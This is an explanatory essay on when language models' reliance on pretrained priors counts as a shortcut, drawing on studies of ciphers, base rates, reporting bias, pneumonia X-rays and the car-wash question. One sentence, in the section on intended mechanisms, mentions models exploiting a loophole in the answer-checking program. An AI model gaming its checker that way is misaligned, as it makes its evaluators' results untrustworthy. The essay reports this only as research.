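# When using pretrained priors counts as a shortcut in language models

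## What a pretrained prior is and what a shortcut is

A large language model is a neural network that continues the text it is given. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. Later stages train it to follow instructions and, in recent systems, to work through a problem before answering. Pretraining makes some answers more probable than others before anyone asks the finished model a question. The model's *pretrained prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers before it takes the specifics of a case into account. The *default answer* is the one these probabilities favour when nothing in the input overrides it.

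A *shortcut* is a way of reaching answers that succeeds on the usual test items but differs from the way the designer or user wanted the model to work (the *intended mechanism*) and fails when the two would give different answers. Using a prior can be a shortcut, but it can also be what a competent reasoner would do, since a doctor shouldn't treat every diagnosis as equally likely before seeing the evidence. Telling the two cases apart is hard, partly because the idea of a shortcut comes from research on much narrower systems.

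### How next-token training produces a prior

During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that did come next a little more probable, and this repeats over the whole corpus. Nobody marks which patterns matter, so the model learns whatever helps prediction, including spelling, grammar, the capital of England and the usual plot of a detective story. Since a question followed by its answer is also text, the same training teaches the model to assign probabilities to answers.

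In *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression means next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from this that if word statistics shaped the model, its accuracy should depend on how probable the correct answer is as text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. A person who can decode one message can decode any other, because the steps are always the same. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 51% of messages right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Its errors can be fluent. With a shift of twelve places, which is much rarer in internet text, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

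A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. It did better overall, but its cipher accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. Both models are old now, so their exact scores matter less here than their bias toward probable text.

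Bayes' rule gives the pull that a prior ought to have. For two candidate answers A and B and some evidence E, its odds form is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The odds of A over B after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds (the odds before seeing it) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true.

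In the cipher, only one message could have produced the coded text, so the likelihood ratio in its favour is infinite and the prior odds should not affect the answer. McCoy and colleagues explain the failure by supposing that a network never estimates the likelihoods perfectly, so several messages remain candidates and the prior helps to pick among them. (They suggest only that a system shaped by this problem should behave somewhat as if it computed a prior and a likelihood as separate numbers, not that it does so.) If static had wiped out half the letters, favouring the more probable sentence would have been the right policy. In the cipher, the prior changed the result even though the input was enough to determine the answer.

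### Three things called a prior

In discussions of language models, the word "prior" refers to at least three things that need to be distinguished: knowledge of facts, base rates, and how often a string of text occurs.

The simplest kind of pretrained prior is knowledge of facts, such as that London is the capital of England or that a car wash cannot clean a car that is somewhere else. Such statements are true or false, and a model can use them in any task that leaves them unsaid. Together with looser regularities, such as that most shops close at night, they make up the model's *world knowledge*.

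A *base rate* is how common something is in a given population before any evidence about the individual case, such as the share of American women of 45 who have diabetes. It supplies the prior odds in Bayes' rule. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) found that language models have poor base rates, even though they contain many facts. The study compared the probabilities that models gave with the real distributions in ten large datasets on the US population, covering topics including health, income, education, spending and crime. On its scale, 0 meant uninformed guessing and 100 meant a match that a statistical test could not distinguish from the survey data. When the prompt asked directly for a probability, the best models averaged 41 on questions that fixed one characteristic of a person and 33 on questions that fixed several. On a subset of the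 harder questions, always giving the population average, regardless of any details about the person, would have scored 46. Measured from that baseline instead of from uninformed guessing, the scores of all the models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are close to zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

How often a phrase appears in text reflects what people write about, and only indirectly what happens in the world. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) examined counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Plane crashes had 604,000 mentions and motorcycle crashes 269,000, although the United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and more than 101,000 motorcycle crashes. People write about what is surprising or important to them and leave out what everyone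 takes for granted. Gordon and Van Durme called the resulting distortion reporting bias.

Language models inherit some of the reporting bias in text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models correctly give impossible events low probability, because such events hardly ever appear in text, but have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) queried large models of the time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias that smaller ones amplify.

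Facts and base rates are information about the world, and a reasoner who ignores them usually does worse. How often a string appears in text is at best a rough sign of such information, and sometimes unrelated to it. For example, when McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears much more often in text, although nothing about the letters made 30 more likely to be the right count.

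### Shortcuts in a network with one training set

The classical account of shortcuts starts from systems that learn one task from one dataset. Researchers gather examples with correct answers and split them at random into a *training set* and a *test set*. They use the training set to choose a rule that turns inputs into answers, then check the rule on the test set, which they did not use to choose it. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, and the test data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) with respect to the training data. Data that differ systematically from both sets, such as X-rays from a hospital that contributed nothing to the dataset, are *out-of-distribution*, or *o.o.d.*

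Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on test pictures from the same distribution (i.i.d.). On out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) pictures, where position no longer matched category, it fell to random guessing because it had learned location instead of shape.

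Around this example they arranged decision rules in four nested classes, each of which lies inside the one above it in the table.

| Class of rule | What its members get right | Example with stars and moons |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Possibly nothing | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel (both shapes have them) |
| Training solutions | The training set | Memorise every training picture |
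| I.i.d. test solutions | The training set and i.i.d. test pictures | Go by location, or count white pixels, since moons are smaller |
| The intended solution | O.o.d. test pictures as well | Go by shape |

A shortcut passes ordinary tests, unlike an overfitted rule, which merely memorises the training data and fails them. Rules based on location, pixel count and shape all score highly on an i.i.d. test, so telling them apart requires pictures in which the objects are moved or resized. The network also couldn't have worked out from its training pictures that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations about it.

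One of their real cases shows that a shortcut can closely resemble sound statistical reasoning. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its answers. Those rates were real base rates, and a doctor who had to guess without seeing the scan might well use them. But the people who built the network wanted it to detect pneumonia from the appearance of the lungs.

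### What pretraining changes

In the stars and moons example, the shortcut exists because the experimenters put the stars at the top right, and a different sample would break the link. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish sampling-induced links, which arise from how the data was collected, from world-induced links, which also hold outside the dataset. Their running example is a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds. If only the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and waterbird is sampling-induced. The link between water and waterbirds is world-induced, because waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, and a representative sample would show it. Steinmann and colleagues count both links as spurious when the task is to judge by the bird itself.

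So the classical picture already allowed for shortcuts that are true of the world, and broad pretraining makes them the normal case. Much of what a pretrained model uses to answer a question comes from outside any task dataset, and a good deal of it is true and useful. Collecting a cleaner dataset would remove a shortcut like the photographer's signature, but it has little effect on true regularities learned in pretraining, and it is no longer obvious that those should be removed.

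The o.o.d. part of the definition is also hard to apply to pretrained models. A researcher can check whether a test picture resembles a single training set, but with a pretrained model, a drop in performance may reflect the distance between the test data and the training and pretraining data combined, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). Some researchers respond by training every model from scratch, which restores the old definition but removes the pretraining in question. For language models, it is hard even to say what the combined data leave out, because, as *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) observes, the corpora are so immense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also defines a benchmark for language models as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, and on that definition a new scoring rule shifts the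 distribution even if every question stays the same.

Researchers still use the old vocabulary for language models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell if one sentence follows from another. One possible shortcut is assuming that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words inside it. That rule fails on "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", which contains the words "the professor recommended the bankers" but does not imply that the professor did so. Yuan and colleagues labelled the items where the second sentence follows as IID and those where it does not as OOD. Google's Gemini-Pro scored 88.6% on the IID items for this shortcut and 48.6% on the OOD items.

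The gap is some evidence that the models use the suspect rule, though a general tendency to answer "yes, it follows" would also produce it. The label "IID" is odd here because the models answered from a prompt, with no task-specific training set for the IID items to resemble. In practice, it means that the suspect rule happens to give the right answer. The label therefore depends on a human judgement about which rule is suspect, rather than on a training set.

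Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the classical definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still lacks a unified formal definition and proposes one for two-way classification. Under this definition, a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature, as judged from samples where the two conflict.

One everyday example of such a conflict is the question of whether to walk or drive to a place 50 metres away. The default answer is to walk, which is right for a coffee shop but useless for someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash, because the car has to be there. The car-wash version spread on social media in February 2026. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up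 answered correctly across repeated trials. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) attributes the mistake to pretraining text in which short distances go with walking, which is plausible, though the paper did not measure those frequencies. Ignorance is probably not the main cause, because *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) found, using similar trick questions, that models could often supply the neglected fact once the prompt dropped the original framing.

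Li and colleagues also varied the distance to both the car wash and a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using seven open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. It was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount, but in six of the seven models this difference was too small to change the answer at short distances. Those six switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. If the need for the car had determined their answers, they would have chosen driving at any distance. But a model that always answers "drive" for a car wash has not solved the problem either, because someone going there to buy a gift card should walk.

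## The intended mechanism, and why a shortcut exists only relative to one

A model that always answers "drive" is right whenever the user wants to wash a car, but it reaches that answer without considering where the car has to be. Designers can therefore have both an *intended function*, which is the answer they want for each possible input, and an *intended mechanism*, which is the way they want the model to reach those answers. Several mechanisms can produce the same function. For example, a child can multiply six by seven by adding or by remembering the times table, and gets 42 either way. If two mechanisms give the same answer to every possible input, no question can reveal which one a model uses, and neither counts as a shortcut relative to the other.

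Researchers often define a shortcut by its mechanism but test for it by comparing answers. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), a paper on language models that write out their reasoning, describes shortcut reasoning as using a hint in the prompt, or a loophole in the program that checks answers, instead of faithfully working through the problem. In the test with hints, a model's reasoning counts as a shortcut if its answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. This test is sensible, but it would miss a model that copies the hint on a problem it could also solve alone.

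### Why the data cannot pick out the intended rule

The argument that shortcuts are relative starts from the fact that many rules fit the same data. In the example from Geirhos and colleagues, each picture of a star or moon can be described by three yes-or-no facts: whether the shape is a star, whether it is in a corner where the training stars were, and whether it has many white pixels. These facts allow 2³ = 8 kinds of picture, but if they always agree in the training set, only two kinds occur there, "yes, yes, yes" (a star) and "no, no, no" (a moon). A rule needs an answer for all eight kinds, and the training pictures determine only two of those answers. The other six can be either star or moon, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the training data perfectly. One rule uses only shape, one only location, and one only the number of white pixels. Another takes a majority vote of the three, and most of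 the rest are combinations few people would think of.

Real datasets allow far more solutions. Bell and Wang (2026) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises their finding that, across many areas of machine learning, models that perform equally well in training behave differently in use.

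All 64 rules score 100% on an ordinary test set, which contains the same two kinds of picture. Real data usually includes some exceptions, such as a cow on a beach. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to use such exceptions to check text classifiers. It gathers the training examples that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one that usually goes with it. If the model still predicts the usual label for these examples, and does so more often than when the cue is absent, it probably relies on the cue. So existing data can sometimes expose a bad rule, but rare exceptions have little effect on an average score.

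In the tidy case, only other inputs can distinguish the rules. A small star in a moon's corner is a star by shape and a moon by location. Someone has to decide whether this picture matters and what the right answer is. The training pictures can't settle that, since exactly half of the 64 rules answer "star" and half "moon". The network that goes by location fails for someone who wants to sort pictures by shape, but it works for someone checking whether a printer puts its symbols in the correct corners, where the rule based on shape fails.

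Geirhos and colleagues, who hold that the intended solution depends on the observer, accept this consequence. On their account, a network that takes a shortcut does learn and generalise, but not "in the intended direction". They also require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution. Testing an object classifier on white noise would change the distribution, but there would be no right answer to compare its output with.

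A rule is therefore a shortcut only relative to an intended mechanism. Inspecting the network's internals could show that it relies on location, but not whether it was supposed to. A more promising objection is that some features are illegitimate regardless of what anyone wants. This objection requires a definition of a shortcut, or of a spurious correlation, that doesn't refer to intentions.

### Can causation do the job?

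In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both correlated variables. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) cites a 1954 paper by Simon for this usage. The definition fits the pneumonia network well, since the metal token on an X-ray does not cause pneumonia.

Intended features often do not cause the answer either. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of skin cancer confirmed by biopsy. The cancer causes the appearance of the skin, and editing the photograph would not change the laboratory result. If the label is instead a doctor's opinion based on the photograph, the photograph does cause the label. Whether a dark patch on the skin causes the label therefore depends on where the label comes from, although a designer would want the model to use the patch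 in both cases.

A feature can be reliable even if it is neither a cause nor an effect of the answer. Bell and Wang mention tides and the brightness of the night, which are related because both depend on the phase of the moon. Brightness doesn't move the sea, but it would be a fair predictor of the tide. A rule that allowed effects of the answer as well as its causes would therefore still exclude some reliable features.

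A practical argument for causal features is that they should keep working when conditions change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For diabetes, they classed education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causes, and high blood pressure and high cholesterol as effects. They trained some models on the causes alone and others on every available feature, then tested them all on the population they were trained on and on a new one. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every feature were more accurate on both populations. Adding effects to the causes also improved accuracy on new populations.

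Nastl and Hardt relied on expert judgement to sort the features, though the result held when they reclassified single features. They also stress that the result does not refute the theory. Causal features have the best worst-case accuracy when everything else about the inputs may change without limit, and in the simulations they did best only when the change was strong. Whether to use only causal features therefore depends on how much change one expects, which the causal diagram alone does not determine.

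Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, use causal diagrams and a list of settings to define shortcut features as those whose relationship with the answer does not carry over from one setting to another, such as a hospital's watermark on a heart trace. This definition depends on intention, because a user has to say which settings count. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* adds that finding such features takes expert knowledge of the causal relationships.

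### Failure to generalise

Most definitions of a shortcut refer to failure on new data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a compact version. It divides the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and compares how each relates to the answer y in training and in deployment (the model's actual use):

Training: P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)

Deployment: P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

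During training, s carries information about the answer that c lacks, but during deployment it carries none. A model takes a shortcut if it relies on s. This definition doesn't mention anyone's wishes, but someone has to specify the deployment distribution. If a hospital network uses a model only on its own patients, the hospital where a scan was taken may remain informative. If the network sells the model elsewhere, the same feature can become spurious without any change to the model or its training data.

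Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which data they mean. They cannot mean all possible data, because one can construct data in which any given correlation fails, which would make every correlation spurious. Limiting the changes to "natural" ones helps only a little, since photographs from another city and from another continent are both natural.

With pretrained models, the training side of the comparison is also hard to define. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. The researchers considered it impractical to label every potentially misleading feature in web-scale training data, so they started from a strong model's errors on existing benchmarks. They used people and a model together to pick out the errors that a misleading correlation seemed to explain, then tested several models on synthetic images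 with and without the suspected feature. The correlations they looked for were "not necessarily irrelevant", but they were not reliable in general. Many pretrained priors fit that description, and whether one is reliable enough depends on the images a user cares about.

### Properties of the feature itself

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* comes closest to a purely mathematical definition. It calls a feature *core* if two inputs share the feature's value exactly when they share the true label. To compare two conflicting features, A and B, it uses two quantities:

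- D(A) covers pairs that differ in A but match in B. It is how often the model gives both inputs the same answer, minus how often their true labels are the same.
- D(B) is the same difference for pairs that match in A but differ in B.

A is a shortcut relative to B if D(A) is smaller than D(B), and the size of the bias is [D(B) − D(A)] / 2.

Suppose A is location, B is shape, the true label is the shape, and the network classifies by location. When two pictures differ in location but match in shape, the network never gives them the same answer, although their true labels always match, so D(A) = 0 − 1 = −1. When they match in location but differ in shape, the reverse holds, so D(B) = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the largest possible value. If the true label is instead the location, as for the person checking the printer, D(A) = 0 − 0 and D(B) = 1 − 1, so the bias is zero. The same network, given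 the same pictures, is no longer using a shortcut. The definition takes the true labels and the set of possible inputs as given, and a designer chooses both.

The paper proves that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. It also proves that if a core feature exists, every model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it. This makes the definition of a shortcut seem too broad. The model's own answer can be treated as a feature and will usually qualify as a shortcut, so even ordinary errors count as shortcuts.

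The paper also associates shortcuts with ease of learning, which researchers can measure without considering what the network is meant to do. In an experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour early in training and the digit only later. But ease of learning is not a fault in itself. If the task had been to sort the digits by colour, the network would have learned the task quickly.

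Some formal definitions assume even more. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. That cannot be true in the training data, where the attribute predicts the label well enough to mislead the model, so anyone applying the definition must already know which attributes are spurious.

### Incomplete, but not arbitrary

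Although these definitions fail, whether a model takes a shortcut is still a question of fact. The answer depends on the intended mechanism, just as whether a suitcase is too heavy depends on the airline's weight limit. Once someone specifies that mechanism, the claim that the model takes a shortcut is either true or false.

People can also have good or bad reasons for their choice of terms. A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector has obvious reasons to want it to work on next year's patients. When reasonable people disagree about what a model is for, more testing won't resolve the disagreement.

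If evaluators define the intended mechanism after seeing the results, their definition may be arbitrary. They could choose whatever mechanism would have avoided the errors, which would make every error a shortcut. Starting from errors is still a reasonable way to look for problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* does so, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle. But a high failure rate on items chosen this way is weak evidence about how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use.

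### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang examined what machine learning researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. They searched a publication database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a freely available text. They drew 200 at random and removed low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections" in network design. They added 16 papers that other papers cited often to the remaining 49. Both of them read these 65 papers and agreed on a set of categories. They then applied the categories to the other 513 papers from the search and found 222 more relevant ones, for a final sample of 287.

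Only 12 of the 287 papers relied on causation. The others gave one or more of four grounds, or no definition at all.

| Ground | What a model should rely on | Papers | What someone still has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) | Which unseen data |
| Relevance | Correlations relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | What the task is |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) | Which harms count |
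| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person would use | 53 (18%) | Which people, and how closely to match them |

The counts show what researchers write, which may differ from how they make decisions, and a popular ground is not necessarily a good one. The last column follows from Bell and Wang's criticisms. On relevance, for instance, they discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, from a well-known image collection. The collection has a label for the fish, a tench, but none for an angler. The angler is irrelevant only because of this list of labels, and the photographer would probably consider the angler relevant.

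### The pneumonia network on all four grounds

The pneumonia network is a good test of these grounds because it used something close to a real base rate. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels listed pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans.

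They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a rule that looked only at the hospital and ignored the image scored 0.861. The network trained on X-rays from both places had these results:

| Test X-rays | AUC |
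|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, absent from training | 0.815 |

Knowing the hospital does not help to rank patients within that hospital, so the two middle scores are a better guide to how well the network read the images. The Indiana score is in the same range, but it is uncertain because only 39 X-rays there had pneumonia. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore looks mostly like the loss of an advantage that existed only in the pooled data.

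Zech and colleagues also tested whether unequal rates were responsible. They built training sets of the same size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on pooled X-rays and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled X-rays but only 0.641 in Indiana. In this more extreme case, the unequal rates apparently did make the network worse at reading X-rays from a new place.

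The base rates partly reflected how the reports were labelled. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, which would raise the true rate of pneumonia there. But the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The network therefore learned how often the label occurred, which is not quite how often patients had pneumonia.

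Judged by *relevance*, whether using the hospital counts as a shortcut depends on the task. If the task is to report whether the lungs show signs of pneumonia, the hospital is irrelevant. If the task is to estimate the probability that a patient has pneumonia, the hospital's pneumonia rate gives the prior odds in Bayes' rule. Taking the rates at face value, those odds are 0.342 / 0.658, or about 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 0.012 / 0.988, or about 0.012, at the NIH. The same finding in the lungs should then give odds of pneumonia about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH.

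Such differences still matter in practice. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compared four medical centres, where between 4.3% and 32.9% of cases had fluid around the lungs. Depending on the centre, between 14% and 89% of the system's positive results for this condition were correct. The samples were small and the system's accuracy also varied between centres, but a doctor who ignored the local rate could badly misread a positive result.

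On *generalisability*, relying on the hospital fails in Indiana but works for new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, at least while pneumonia rates there stay the same. On *human-likeness*, no radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a metal token. But doctors do consider a patient's history and circumstances, and Zech and colleagues point out that a finding on an X-ray is not enough for a diagnosis. The network's use of context is therefore less like a radiologist describing an image than a physician deciding on treatment. Geirhos and colleagues add that in medicine people may want a system that does better than humans, in which case it need not work the way humans do.

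*Harmfulness* depends on how a hospital uses the score. If doctors apply one cut-off everywhere, a sick patient at the NIH is more likely to fall below it than an equally sick patient at Mount Sinai, and may go untreated. If administrators use the scores only to predict how many beds each hospital will need for pneumonia, the same reliance on the hospital is harmless and probably helpful. (Harm to social groups raises further questions, because a correlation can be accurate and still be unfair to act on.)

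### What a charge of shortcut use must name

Whether the pneumonia network uses a shortcut depends on its task, the population of inputs, and what information its answer is allowed to use, so a claim of shortcut use has to specify all three. A complete claim could specify that the task is to report signs of pneumonia, that the inputs include X-rays from hospitals absent from training, and that the answer may use information about the lungs but not about the hospital. The results of Zech and colleagues support that claim, but they would not if the task were to estimate each patient's risk at the two original hospitals.

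The population is easy to overlook because a cue can work at every hospital and still fail for the patients who need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that learned to detect the tube could score well on X-rays from any hospital, but in an emergency department it would miss patients whom nobody has treated yet.

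What the answer may depend on can be built into a test. An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should leave its judgement alone. They write the requirement as

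f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Here f is the model, z and z′ are two values of the thing that should not matter, and X(z) and X(z′) are the inputs that would result from each, with everything else unchanged. The mathematics does not determine what z should be, and Veitch and colleagues say each analyst must judge that for the particular problem. For example, when a program predicts a film's rating from a review, whether it is reasonable to let the genre influence the prediction depends on the use.

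A *sensitivity test* changes something that should affect the answer and checks that the answer changes accordingly. Testers need both sensitivity and invariance tests, because a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test. If someone wants to wash a car, moving the car wash from 50 metres away to 500 is an invariance test, since driving is right at either distance. Changing the errand to buying a gift card 50 metres away is a sensitivity test, and a model that always answers "drive" fails it.

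*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) combines the two kinds for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, instruction A always comes with one irrelevant visual cue and instruction B with another. The test swaps the cues. A robot that follows the instruction passes, and one that attempts the task that went with the cue in training has taken the shortcut. A drop in accuracy could come from the shortcut or from plain incompetence, so the researchers count attempts at the wrong task separately from other failures.

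The same pair of inputs can test whether a model ignores a difference or whether it uses that difference. Suppose two X-rays show identical lungs, but one comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. If the task is to report signs of pneumonia, the model should give the same answer for both. If the task is to estimate the patient's risk, its answers should differ, so a model that passes under one description of the task fails under the other.

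Testers cannot hide the hospital just by covering up the metal token, because on average almost three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source. A network also shouldn't ignore every trace of the source. Mount Sinai stored its emergency X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air looked white, and a network has to detect this to read the lungs correctly. But its final answer about the same lungs should not depend on which machine took the picture.

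A model sometimes needs a feature that it should not rely on alone. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast punctuation in a review, which a model should ignore when judging whether the review is positive, with words such as "not", which even an ideal reader has to use, although "not good" and "not bad" point in opposite directions. Similarly, a reasoner needs many pretrained priors when the evidence leaves several answers open, but should set them aside when the evidence settles the question. A test therefore has to vary both the strength of the evidence and the plausibility of the answer.

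## Spurious correlations in language and the need for default knowledge

Most words are features that a model needs but shouldn't rely on alone. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but "it's amazing that anyone finished this film" is not praise. In 2021 and 2022, four papers on language models drew different conclusions from this. One argued that every link between a single word and the answer is spurious, and another replied that a model without such links would lack a central part of language understanding.

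The papers on spurious correlations in language were mainly about *dataset artefacts*, which are links between a feature and the answer that come from how one dataset was collected. A well-known case is in SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs for which people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 of the training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. The task itself doesn't explain this imbalance, since "nobody" can also appear in a sentence that follows from the first. Pretrained priors are often true, so an argument against artefacts does not automatically apply to them.

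### The case against every single word

The most sweeping position is that of Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They assume that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature carries information about the answer on its own. To state this formally, let each feature xᵢ be 1 if a text contains a certain word and 0 if it does not, and let y be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The task is a *competency problem* if

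P(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every i

With three possible answers, as in SNLI, each must have probability 1/3 given any single word, so only combinations of words carry information about the answer. Gardner and colleagues argue that a model that relies on single words has learned something about people's habits, such as how often reviewers use a word, instead of how words combine to form meaning.

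Real film reviews are not a competency problem, because the word "amazing" does go with praise. Gardner and colleagues accept this. They say the word helps someone who wants to sort reviews accurately, but is "a red herring" for someone who wants to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their claim therefore depends on the purpose, as other claims about shortcuts do. But their headline version, that all such correlations are spurious, is easy to read as a claim about language itself.

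They also explain why people rarely manage to produce balanced data. Imagine that someone draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever an example contains "amazing" and is negative, the person finds it odd and throws it back with probability r. Out of 200 examples with the word, 100 are positive and 100 negative. If r is 0.5, the person keeps all 100 positive ones but only 50 of the negative ones, so 100 out of 150, or 67%, of the examples with "amazing" are now positive. In general,

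P(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r is 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues think the outcome resembles what human bias does to datasets, though they do not think people literally work this way.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, since r stays the same. It even makes the artefact easier to detect, and so easier for a model to learn. To measure how surprising an observed share p would be in balanced data, they use

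z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of examples with the word. Suppose r is only 0.1, which makes the expected share 52.6%. With 100 examples, z is about 0.5, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 examples it is about 5.3, which could not. When Gardner and colleagues ran the three-answer version of this test on the 28,000 different words in SNLI, they found a very large number of artefacts, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near".

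To check whether models use these weak links, they gave two small language models single-word inputs. In the model trained on SNLI, words strongly linked to an answer raised that answer's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words that had no strong link. In the model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are very unnatural. The test therefore measures the expectation a model attaches to a word and may not reflect how the model treats that word in a full sentence.

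Before a pretrained model sees any task dataset, it already has many expectations about words, such as that "amazing" usually signals a positive review. If a test is balanced so that half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative, the model still has this expectation, but it no longer helps. A model that does badly on such a test probably relies too much on individual words, and someone who wants to test understanding can fairly call this a shortcut. The result doesn't show that the model is wrong about how people write reviews, or that it would do better on real reviews without this knowledge.

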